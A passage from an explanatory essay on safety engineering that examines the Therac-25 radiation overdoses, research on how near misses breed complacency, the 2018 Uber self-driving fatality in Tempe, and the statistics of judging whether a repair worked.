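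AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 would have supported the engineers' answer. It was a fault tree, in which analysts start from a hazard and work backwards through the failures that could cause it, giving each a probability. AECL excluded any remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It added that software does not wear out, which is true, but a program can contain errors from the start. The tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 in a billion. AECL did not justify either number, and both seem to cover only faults in the computer's hardware. An engineer who consulted the tree after an overdose could have concluded that the computer was almost certainly not to blame, because the analysis left out the most likely way for it to fail.

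AECL had also tested the software less thoroughly than its statements suggested. Its quality assurance manager told a meeting of Therac-25 users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When questioned, he said he meant "2,700 hours of use". Ordinary use repeats the same few sequences at the operators' own pace. A software tester would also have corrected entries at different speeds and pressed keys in the wrong order to see what the program did. In a deposition, the manager described only a "small amount" of software testing on a simulator. AECL mostly tested the complete machine, and told the FDA in 1986 that there was no single test plan for the software.

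One programmer wrote that software over several years, partly from code for an older machine, and left AECL in 1986. None of the employees questioned in one lawsuit could describe his education or experience, and the parties settled before the lawyers could question him. Leveson and Turner could learn nothing about his background, so the public record doesn't show what he had been asked to guard against.

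### Hamilton: a plausible cause and a safer machine

Seven weeks after the Marietta accident, on 26 July 1985, a 40-year-old woman came to a cancer clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, for her 24th treatment. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to continue, as operators normally did, and the same thing happened four more times. A hospital technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. The woman had described a tingling shock in her hip. She returned three days later with burning pain and swelling, and the clinic took the machine out of service. An AECL technician later estimated her dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November, but the autopsy found that she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation damage.

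This time AECL accepted that something had gone wrong and sent an engineer, who could not reproduce the failure. AECL suspected that one of the turntable's microswitches had briefly failed, so its engineers wired in that fault to see what would happen. They found that a single wrong signal from the switches could give the computer an ambiguous position for the turntable, and that a locking pin could extend when the turntable was well out of place. AECL changed the design so that the computer could tolerate one faulty switch, and made the software track the turntable while it moved.

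These repairs were worth making, but the experiment showed only that a failed switch could cause trouble, not that one had failed in Hamilton. In its final report to the FDA, AECL admitted that it had only a suspicion and could not be "firm on the exact cause". The quality assurance manager later testified that tests on the switch had been "inconclusive". Leveson and Turner think a software error was probably responsible, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those in a later accident that AECL traced to software. An FDA official reached the same view in 1987, but no one has proved it.

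AECL nevertheless told hospitals that the new design reduced the hazard rate by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. If microswitch failures had accounted for 99% of the risk of an overdose, even a perfect repair would have made the machine only 100 times safer, because the other 1% would remain. A 100,000-fold improvement required all other causes together, including every software error, to make up no more than one part in 100,000 of the original risk. AECL could not have known that the other risks were this small when it was unsure what had caused the one overdose it was investigating.

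Leveson and Turner could only guess where the figure came from. A microswitch typically has a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000, and AECL may have combined this with the probabilities for other interlocks. If an accident requires two safeguards to fail independently, an analyst can multiply their failure probabilities and get a very small number. But on the Therac-25 the same software read the switches and controlled the beam, so one programming error could defeat several safeguards at once. The calculation may have been a fair estimate of how often switches would fail, but AECL presented it as an estimate of the machine's safety.

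Others wanted a safeguard that would work whatever the cause. In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended that AECL add a potentiometer, which would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. In November, Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent interlock and for dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment, so that operators could no longer continue by pressing the P key. AECL did not install the interlock, but it reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three. In January 1986, the clinic's lawyer reported four more incidents with the turntable and asked again for the potentiometer, but AECL still did not install it.

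AECL wrote to four US users on 1 August 1985, asking them to check the equipment's position by eye before each treatment. The letter did not mention that a patient had been hurt. After the microswitch repair, AECL told users they could return to normal procedures.

### Yakima and Tyler: no similar case

AECL finished modifying the Therac-25 at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, in Washington State, in September 1985. In December a woman treated there developed red stripes on her hip, and the staff looked for causes. The slots in the machine's blocking trays, which shape the beam, could have produced stripes, but the hospital had thrown the trays away before anyone realised the reaction was abnormal. Chemotherapy seemed an unlikely cause because it would have affected other parts of her body too. The patient slept with a heating pad, so the staff X-rayed it and found that its wires did not match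 the stripes.

On 31 January 1986 the hospital in Yakima wrote to AECL about a woman injured after treatment on its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. A technical support supervisor replied on 24 February that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25" or by operator error. He gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage to this or other patients". AECL changed nothing, and the hospital recorded the cause as unknown. A year later, after another overdose there, staff examined the woman again and found dead tissue under her skin. She recovered after surgery.

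The Yakima hospital's physicist later explained why they had accepted the answer about the burn. After guessing that a switch was at fault in Hamilton, AECL had installed new safety devices and claimed an improvement of five orders of magnitude, so "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

By the time of that letter, AECL had investigated a radiation injury in Hamilton and recalled the machine for repairs. It had also received Still's call about Marietta, and perhaps notice of the lawsuit. The supervisor may not have known all this, since FDA investigators' comments suggest that AECL had no system for following up reports of suspected accidents. If he didn't know, his statement that there were no similar cases meant only that he had not heard of any.

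At the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, the Therac-25 had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x", for X-rays, for a man who was due to receive electron treatment on his upper back. She corrected the entry, saw "beam ready" and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 units out of 202. She pressed P to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or hear him until he pounded on the treatment room door.

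The only explanation of Malfunction 54 on the machine was a label that called it a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The doctor suspected an electric shock. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, found the machine correctly calibrated, and the centre treated more patients that day. The patient had probably received 16,500 to 25,000 rads over about a centimetre, and he died five months later.

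Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Hager says he also asked about other overexposures, and that AECL staff, including the quality assurance manager, told him they knew of none. If his account is accurate, the answer was wrong, because AECL had dealt with the Hamilton accident only months before. The engineers suggested an electrical fault as the cause, but an independent engineering firm found that the machine did not seem capable of giving a patient a shock.

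That result ruled out the only explanation AECL had offered for the burn. The centre still put the machine back into service on 7 April, convinced that it was working properly. The machine's calibration was satisfactory, and AECL had said there had been no other cases.

The absence of other cases partly resulted from AECL's earlier replies. Once AECL had told Yakima that its machine could not have caused the burn, AECL did not count that burn as a case when Tyler asked. Other hospitals could not easily correct AECL's account. US rules at the time required manufacturers to report serious injuries to the FDA but did not require hospitals to report them to anyone, and users learned of problems mostly by talking to one another. When users complained about this later in 1986, AECL's representative said the company did not wish to spread rumours and had no policy to "keep things quiet". Caution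 about unproven reports is reasonable, but AECL could have told users about the Hamilton injury without saying what had caused it.

### Who reproduced the fault

Four days after the machine returned to service, the same operator in Tyler treated a man with skin cancer on his face. She again typed "x", corrected it to "e" and turned on the beam. This time the intercom worked, and she heard a loud noise and then the patient moaning for help. The screen showed Malfunction 54. The man told her he felt "fire" on the side of his face. He died three weeks later, and the autopsy found radiation damage to his brain.

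Hager stopped using the machine at once and called AECL. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and the two of them repeated it until Malfunction 54 appeared. The malfunction depended on how quickly the operator made the correction, and Hager had to practise before he could edit fast enough to produce it at will. His first measurement gave 804 rads, but he realised that his instrument had saturated, just as the machine's own chambers had. After he adjusted it, he measured more than 4,000 rads.

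The next day an AECL engineer phoned to say he could not reproduce the error. Hager told him to type faster, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam.

AECL's engineers presumably knew the machine's design better than Hager did, but they did not type as fast as the operator, and nobody had thought to treat typing speed as a condition of the test. When engineers fail to reproduce a malfunction, they learn only that it does not happen under the conditions they tried, and those conditions may leave out the one that triggers it. The operator was the best source on the missing condition. Hager also knew that two patients had been burned after the same message, which made it much harder to believe that the machine was sound.

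AECL may have had an earlier chance to look at this part of the program. Its quality control manager testified that staff had found a "cursor up" problem in the machine's service mode at Kennestone and another clinic in 1985. AECL believed it had fixed the problem both times. Leveson and Turner could not establish whether the problem was related to the Tyler accidents.

### What forced the hardware changes

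On 15 April 1986 AECL reported the accident to the FDA and wrote to every user. It told them to stop using the cursor-up key, remove the key's cap and disable the switch with tape or other insulation. The letter did not describe the defect or the danger. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective, told AECL to notify its customers properly and required a corrective action plan.

AECL's first plan, in June, was to fix the editing fault and add a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single abnormally high pulse, independently of the software. The FDA kept asking for specifications, a test plan and an analysis of how the new software would interact with the old. In September, AECL still had not supplied a test plan, but it claimed that its changes improved safety "by many orders of magnitude" and virtually eliminated the possibility of lethal doses like those in Tyler. Hospitals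 continued to treat patients during these exchanges.

On 17 January 1987, a patient at Yakima was due to receive a total of 86 rads. The operator lined him up with the turntable in the field-light position, then gave the command to return it to the treatment position. The beam came on, but the console showed no dose, and after five or six seconds the machine paused. The operator pressed P to proceed. The patient probably received 8,000 to 10,000 rads. His skin developed the same striped pattern that the hospital had seen a year earlier, and he died in April. He already had terminal cancer, so his family claimed that the overdose had hastened his death and made it more painful.

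In AECL's tests, the machine again seemed to work perfectly. Its engineers spent a week on the hardware before they examined the software and found the counter that returned to zero. The repair to the editing fault would not have corrected this one. AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the full set of changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the accident, but nine months later nobody had installed them.

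AECL easily fixed the counter by changing the program to store a constant instead of adding 1 each time. An FDA division director wrote in February that, "based upon past history", he was not convinced that the software was free of other errors that could cause serious injury. The FDA and the Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25, and the FDA insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. AECL had announced on 3 February that it would add the interlock, along with the potentiometer that the Hamilton consultant had recommended 17 months earlier.

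The users, who had formed a group in 1986, also pushed for these changes. Some had already added their own safeguards, and AECL had called one at a Vancouver clinic redundant. In March 1987 the users met AECL and the regulators and agreed on a list of modifications in one day. They also asked for an independent evaluation of the software. AECL's representative said that this "might not be possible", and that two outside experts had reviewed the code, but he could not name them. When AECL finally sent test results for the editing repair, an FDA reviewer noticed that the figures showed the repair did not work. AECL said that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and it promised to repeat the test.

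Under the final plan of July 1987, the beam could not turn on with the turntable in the field-light position, and operators had to re-enter the whole treatment after any dose-related interruption. A further safety analysis called for ten more hardware changes. This time AECL included software errors, but gave them all the same failure rate, one per 10,000 hours, based on the machine's past performance. Leveson and Turner compared this to giving every possible failure of a car the same probability. AECL also had an outside consultant inspect the code. He could not establish much confidence in the software that controlled the beam's spread and energy, so AECL added interlocks there that did not depend on the computer.

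Edward Miller, an FDA official who had worked on the case, wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences from any that remained. This was the first argument for using the machine that relied on limiting the harm bugs could do rather than on having found them all.

### Thirty years later

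Leveson (2017) returned to the case in *The Therac-25* and found that engineers were still replacing hardware safeguards with software and assuming that reused code is safe because it has run for a long time. She considered the FDA's response impressive once the agency understood the accidents, but its later follow-through weak.

The Therac-25's small memory limited the records it could keep of its own operation, whereas modern systems record a great deal. Leveson argues that the difficulty now is recognising the dangerous pattern in that data before an accident. The Therac-25 was also unusual in failing because of coding errors. In nearly all software accidents, she says, the program did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong. Boeing's MCAS fits that description better than the Therac-25 does.

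She is most critical of numbers like AECL's factor of 100,000. She writes that in 30 years of helping investigate accidents and reading reports on software accidents, she found in every case that a probabilistic risk assessment had convinced decision-makers the accident could not happen. Engineers and managers often kept believing the assessment after a serious event had shown it to be wrong. This is strong evidence that people can keep trusting such assessments after they have been contradicted, but her sample consists of accidents, so it cannot show how often the assessments are wrong in general.

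As an alternative, Leveson points to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that somebody can verify by observation, measurement or test, so it excludes probabilities about the future. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years. In the following 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. The rule about evidence was only one part of SUBSAFE, so it may not explain all of the improvement, but the record is evidence against the claim, which engineers made to Leveson, that nobody can make safety decisions without a calculated risk.

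## How near misses and human rescues come to count as success

Unlike AECL, which had to account for injured patients, a system's builders have no injuries to explain after a near miss and can easily count it as a success. Somebody records that the trip or shift ended safely, and confidence in the system rises, even though its error was a reason for less confidence. Uber's self-driving test programme relied by design on people to step in when its cars made such errors, and in March 2018 one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

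### What a clean record measures

Suppose a self-driving test car meets 200 people who are crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Good software fails to react to one such person in 1,000, and poor software to one in 20. In both cases a supervisor behind the wheel catches 98% of the failures. The company then has an 82% chance of seeing no collisions with the poor software, compared with 99.6% with the good software. A record without collisions is therefore weak evidence about which software the company has. The number of rescues is much better evidence, since there would be about ten with the poor software and probably none with the good.

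The clean record reflects the software and the supervisor together, and it holds only while the supervisor stays alert. If the supervisor begins to catch only 60% of the failures, the poor software will hit about four people in the next 200 encounters, even though the software itself is unchanged. Boeing was guessing at this same catch rate when it assumed how quickly pilots would react. The rescuer can also make the mistake, as when a remote assistant gave a robotaxi the wrong answer at a school bus.

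A company can still reasonably rely on human supervisors. If it has measured how often they miss a failure, it can include that rate in its risk estimate, as an engineer would for a backup pump. The mistake is to treat a safe outcome as evidence about the software alone and then relax supervision because of it.

### How people judge a lucky escape

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people count near misses as successes. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated the manager of an uncrewed spacecraft mission. In one version of the story, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused trouble after launch, but the craft survived because of its chance alignment with the sun. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and the manager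 who lost the craft significantly lower. The manager's decisions were the same in all three versions, so the participants were judging the outcome.

In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had participants control a rover on Mars and choose between a safer and a riskier course. Two groups saw the same data on failures, but one also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier course more often. The researchers distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and argue that the extra paragraph made the danger feel smaller while the stated odds stayed the same.

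Past survival is usually very little evidence that a danger is smaller than estimated, so it is a weak defense of the second group. If a storm has a 5% chance of wrecking a rover, the rover will survive two storms in a row about 90% of the time, so two safe trips give almost no reason to doubt the 5%.

Whether people relax after a near miss can depend on how they see it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) distinguished resilient near misses, which look like disasters that did not happen, from vulnerable ones, which look like disasters that almost happened. People who saw an event as a resilient near miss underestimated the next danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a vulnerable near miss countered this effect and made them more willing to take precautions. The pattern appeared in scenarios about a household facing a hurricane,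 a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm, and among people with varying real experience of such hazards.

This suggests that the wording of incident reports matters for a company testing a machine. The same event could truthfully be reported as a resilient near miss ("The operator took over and the trip continued") or as a vulnerable one ("The car would have hit a man at 40 mph").

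These experiments do not quite cover rescues, because Tinsley and colleagues limited their definition of a near miss to good outcomes that depended on chance and excluded last-minute heroics. An observer might reasonably be more reassured by a trained operator's intervention than by a lucky alignment with the sun, because the operator will be there next time. Applying the results to test drivers is therefore an inference, though it seems a fair one where nobody has measured how reliable the driver is.

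The same team has repeated the result several times. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied how people responded to flood and hurricane threats, and Newswise reported that the effect appeared in professional risk experts as well as the general public. In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people who read about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions against a hurricane than either people who read nothing about earlier storms or people who read about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. General appetite for risk was the same in every group, but the harmless near miss made people more optimistic, and that optimism accounted for the weaker precautions.

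Evidence from real storms is more mixed. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023) surveyed 871 Florida residents as the hurricane approached in 2019, then questioned 255 of the same households a few months later. The hurricane never made landfall in Florida, and people were less worried about flooding than they had been during the threat. That fits the near-miss effect, but people would also worry less because the storm had gone. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes an older study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of evacuations in South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran followed. Dow and Cutter found no sign that the false alarm over Bertha had made people ignore the warning about Fran.

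A near miss can also affect the person who has just had one. Dariusz Dolinski and Ewa Odachowska found that, in simulated city traffic, volunteers who had just escaped an accident were almost three times as likely to crash in the next dangerous situation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crash Risks May Spike Immediately After a Near Miss*. The effect is short-lived and need not involve any change in belief about the risk, but it gives companies a reason not to assume that an operator who has just made one rescue is ready for another.

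### Uber's cars and the people who supervised them

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account of Uber's programme. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber set up its self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015. By March 2018 the division had 40 modified Volvo XC90s in Tempe, Arizona, and employed 254 operators there to sit behind the wheel and take over when necessary.

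The software could recognise pedestrians, but Uber had not programmed it to account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross the road. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the record of its earlier positions. It treated unidentified objects as stationary.

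Uber knew that people cross in the middle of the block. Its three-week training course used motorised dummies on a closed track to teach trainees to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks as well as on them. Operators told investigators that they met people crossing mid-block while driving in autonomous mode on public roads. The company had prepared its operators for a hazard that it had left out of its software's predictions. An encounter could end safely because the software tracked the person correctly, the person waited, or the operator braked, and a record of collisions would look the same in each case.

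The operator was also Uber's main safeguard in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required very hard or very sudden braking, the software first delayed that braking for one second. Uber introduced this "action suppression" because false alarms could make the car brake violently for something that was not there. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take control, but the software did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. If the danger remained afterwards and the permitted braking could still prevent the collision, the car braked. If that braking could no longer prevent it, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

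Braking hard for phantom obstacles can cause a rear-end crash, and the NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system under development. But the delay left the operator responsible for the most urgent second, with no signal that the delay had started. Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, rather than whenever the software had misclassified something, which left them little time to act.

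Volvo had fitted the car with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated the Tempe crash with its own system working, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking steadily in a straight line, so it probably overstates the Volvo system's performance somewhat. Thatcham Research, a British research group, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

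### A reassuring list of crashes

Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber, usually from behind. In two more, passing pedestrians vandalised the car. The Uber hit something only twice, once when it struck a bent post sticking out of a bicycle lane and once when the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

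All 37 events on this list involved contact or vandalism, so it leaves out every rescue that worked. Someone who sorted the events by fault would have been reassured, because only the bent post looks like a plain failure of the software. The list also omits the reason so many drivers ran into the back of the Ubers. They may have been careless, or the cars may have braked in ways that other drivers did not expect.

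Uber's operators could record a rescue on a tablet after taking over, by pressing an icon marked "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation or "Autonomy" for odd but harmless behaviour. To learn what a takeover prevented, engineers need to work out what the car would have done without it, for instance by replaying the sensor data in a simulator. Uber later ran such a simulation of the Tempe crash to see how its newer software would have behaved.

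Counting takeovers can also mislead. California requires companies to report every year how often their systems disengage. Critics cited by the NTSB pointed out that a company can lower its count by letting its cars get closer to danger before handing over control, while a more cautious company will look worse. A takeover count is useful only if the company keeps its rules for taking over constant and examines what each takeover prevented.

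### From two operators to one

When Uber's programme began, each car carried a driver who watched the road and a second person who sat beside them and noted anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the driver, who made the notes on a tablet. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

Uber said that the tablet had made the notes simple enough for one person and that the change let it put more cars on the road. Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman of the NTSB, argued in a statement attached to the report that Uber dropped the observer partly because "everything was going so well". If he was right, this is an example of the near-miss mechanism, because Uber treated a good record with two people as a reason to use one. But Landsberg did not cite a document showing that anyone at Uber reasoned this way,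 and the company's own explanation would be enough to account for the decision.

Whatever the motive, the change removed a person who might have spotted a hazard or told the driver to look up. It also gave the driver a reason to look away from the road. The NTSB reviewed decades of research and concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring automated systems. People who rarely see the machine fail stop watching for failures, an effect called automation complacency. Better software can therefore lower the share of failures that operators catch, because they have fewer occasions to intervene.

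Uber had evidence that operators were breaking its rule against using phones. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, and recordings made between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 operators breaking the rule. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. But managers seldom looked at the videos unless somebody had already reported a problem, so the true number could have been much higher. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management.

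On 13 March 2018, five days before one of Uber's self-driving cars killed somebody, Robbie Miller emailed senior colleagues with concerns about the cars. Miller was a manager who worked on operations in the company's self-driving truck programme. The Information, a technology news site, published parts of the message that December. Miller wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that some operators did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained. His count is hard to reconcile with the official list of 37 crashes and incidents in 18 months, but the two may cover different things. The list includes only cars in autonomous mode, and Miller may have counted small scrapes and manual driving too. He treated minor damage as a warning about the whole programme, which is how people respond to a vulnerable near miss.

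### The last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018 Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there. An Uber was approaching at about 44 mph on its second lap of an 11-mile test route. The fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. The car's data show what happened next:

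1. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar detected Herzberg some 350 feet ahead. The software classified her as a vehicle that was not in the car's path.
2. From 5.2 to 2.7 seconds, it switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". With each switch it lost her earlier positions, so it predicted either that she was standing still or that she was travelling along the next lane.
3. At 2.6 seconds, it reclassified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that the bicycle would also stay in the next lane.
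4. At 1.5 seconds, it classified her as "other" again, now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her.
5. At 1.2 seconds, it placed her fully in the car's path. There was no longer room to steer around her, and the one-second delay began.
6. At 0.2 seconds, the delay ended. The car sounded an alert and started its plan to slow down gently.

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She died at the scene.

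The sensors had tracked her for more than five seconds, so the failure lay mainly in what the software did with their data. Removing the one-second delay might not have saved her. By rough arithmetic, the car was about 75 feet away when the delay began. If it had braked at once with the greatest force Uber allowed, it would have hit her at under 20 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and under that limit the car would have hit her at over 30 mph. The chance to avoid the collision came earlier, while the software was repeatedly discarding its record of where she had been.

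Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it had put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It had also removed the one-second delay, made the software keep an object's path history when the object's classification changed, and added mid-block crossing to the possible goals for a pedestrian. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. A company can tune its software to pass a simulation of a known crash, so this result does not show how the system would have handled the next unusual pedestrian.

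Uber also now kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Its engineers had moved their own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands. The incompatibility between the two systems had been real, but they solved it within nine months once they had a strong enough reason.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Account records showed that her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone, and that she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the first lap she had looked down for 26 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted her.

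The investigators also asked whether a careful driver could have done better. They allowed for the bend the car was leaving and checked the street lighting at night. They concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a weak safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while probably impaired by methamphetamine. According to Streetsblog, Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' task was.

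Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company. She recommended that the police get an expert opinion on what the operator should have been able to see. A grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

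In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the people nearest to an automated system, as Vasquez was, with the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A person becomes a "moral crumple zone" when the blame falls on them even though they had only limited control over what the system did, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

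Much of the Tempe case fits her argument. Uber, not Vasquez, chose to switch off Volvo's braking, remove the second operator and leave mid-block crossings out of the software's predictions, and it relied on her to make up for all of these decisions. Investigators found no sign that Uber had ever checked the video of her at work, though it had given her an award for her performance a few months before the crash.

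The fit is poor in one respect, because Elish's operators have little real control, whereas Vasquez could have stopped the car at any moment by braking. She knew that Uber banned phones, and no alarm or confusing display competed for her attention. The NTSB described her longest look away as deliberate, and also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Both descriptions can be true, because somebody can choose to look at a screen and find that choice easy, having learned from 73 earlier trips that nothing happens when they do. That makes the choice easier to understand, but she was still responsible for it.

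An attentive operator would probably have prevented Herzberg's death, and so would software that kept track of her earlier positions. The case against Vasquez concerned her conduct that night and does not weaken the criticism of Uber's design. The company's part matters more for preventing another death, because if Uber had merely replaced Vasquez, her successor would have sat alone in the same car, supervising the same software, and managers would still seldom have looked at the video.

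## How much trouble-free running shows that a repair worked

After a repair, the machine usually goes back into use and people wait to see whether the failure returns. AECL did not wait long before claiming that its microswitch repair had made the Therac-25 safer by a factor of 100,000. A simple calculation shows how long to wait, which for rare failures is often longer than people expect. In 2025 and 2026, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent this.

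### Counting clean runs

Suppose a robotaxi fleet wrongly passes a stopped school bus once in every 5,000 encounters. Engineers install a repair, and the fleet meets 5,000 more stopped school buses without a violation. Even if the repair did nothing, the chance of this result would be about 37%, because each encounter would still have a 4,999 in 5,000 chance of ending without a violation, and that fraction raised to the power of 5,000 is about 0.37.

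When failures arrive at a constant low rate, the chance of seeing none in n encounters is e^(−rate × n), where e is about 2.718. In the example, rate × n is 1, so the chance is e^(−1), or 37%. It falls to 14% for 10,000 encounters and 5% for 15,000.

The same formula shows which failure rates a clean run makes implausible. Setting e^(−rate × n) equal to 0.05 gives a rate of almost exactly 3/n, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean run of n encounters would happen less than 5% of the time. That does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. After 15,000 clean encounters the bound is 1 in 5,000, which was the failure rate before the repair. So the fleet needs a clean run three times as long as the old average gap between failures just to show that the repair lowered the rate at all. To show that it cut the rate by at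 least 90%, the fleet would need 150,000 clean encounters.

The calculation works only if the new encounters resemble the ones in which the machine used to fail. The fuses on the Therac-20 in Chicago stopped tripping for months at a time because no new class of students was using the machine, so those months were no evidence that the fault had gone. Similarly, a fleet that drives through the summer holidays adds miles to its record but meets very few school buses. The calculation also requires somebody to notice each failure.

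Engineers can test a repair much faster if they can reproduce the failure. Suppose the unrepaired system fails half the time when they recreate the conditions. If the repair did nothing, ten clean attempts in a row would have only a 0.1% chance of happening, so they are as strong evidence as about 35,000 clean encounters on the road. But they show only that this trigger no longer causes the failure, and the system may have other triggers.

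### What certainty does to the evidence

Suppose one failure occurs in the 5,000 encounters after the repair. How much this should worry the designer depends on how sure they already were that the repair had worked. If the only two possibilities are that the repair cut the failure rate by 90% or that it did nothing, the expected number of failures is 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second.

If m failures are expected, the chance of exactly one is m × e^(−m), which is 9.0% if the repair worked and 36.8% if it did nothing. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.246, so one failure is about four times as likely if the repair did nothing. Under Bayes' rule, the designer multiplies the earlier odds that the repair worked by this ratio. If the designer was 80% sure, the odds fall from 4:1 to 0.98:1, a probability of about 50%. If the designer was 99% sure, they fall from 99:1 to 24:1, which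 is still 96%.

Each further failure is ten times as likely if the repair did nothing, so it divides the odds by another ten:

| Failures in the next 5,000 encounters | Odds multiplied by | Designer who was 80% sure | Designer who was 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.46 | 91% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0.246 | 50% | 96% |
| 2 | 0.0246 | 9% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.00246 | 1% | 20% |

Both designers updated their beliefs correctly, and starting at 99% would be fine for someone whose record justified it. But if only 80% of the repairs that the second designer is 99% sure of actually work, that designer should have started at 80% and dropped to 50% after the first failure. Instead, it takes three failures for the designer's confidence to fall below 50%, and each failure might injure somebody. A designer who started at 99.9% would still be 71% sure after the third.

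A designer can also keep believing that a repair worked by attributing a new failure to a different cause. The failure count for the repaired fault then stays at zero, and the designer's confidence rises. This attribution is sometimes correct, because several faults can produce the same behaviour, but it needs evidence other than the belief that the repair worked. Even if the new failure did have a different cause, the public still faces the same danger.

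### Why a falling failure rate can leave the worst faults

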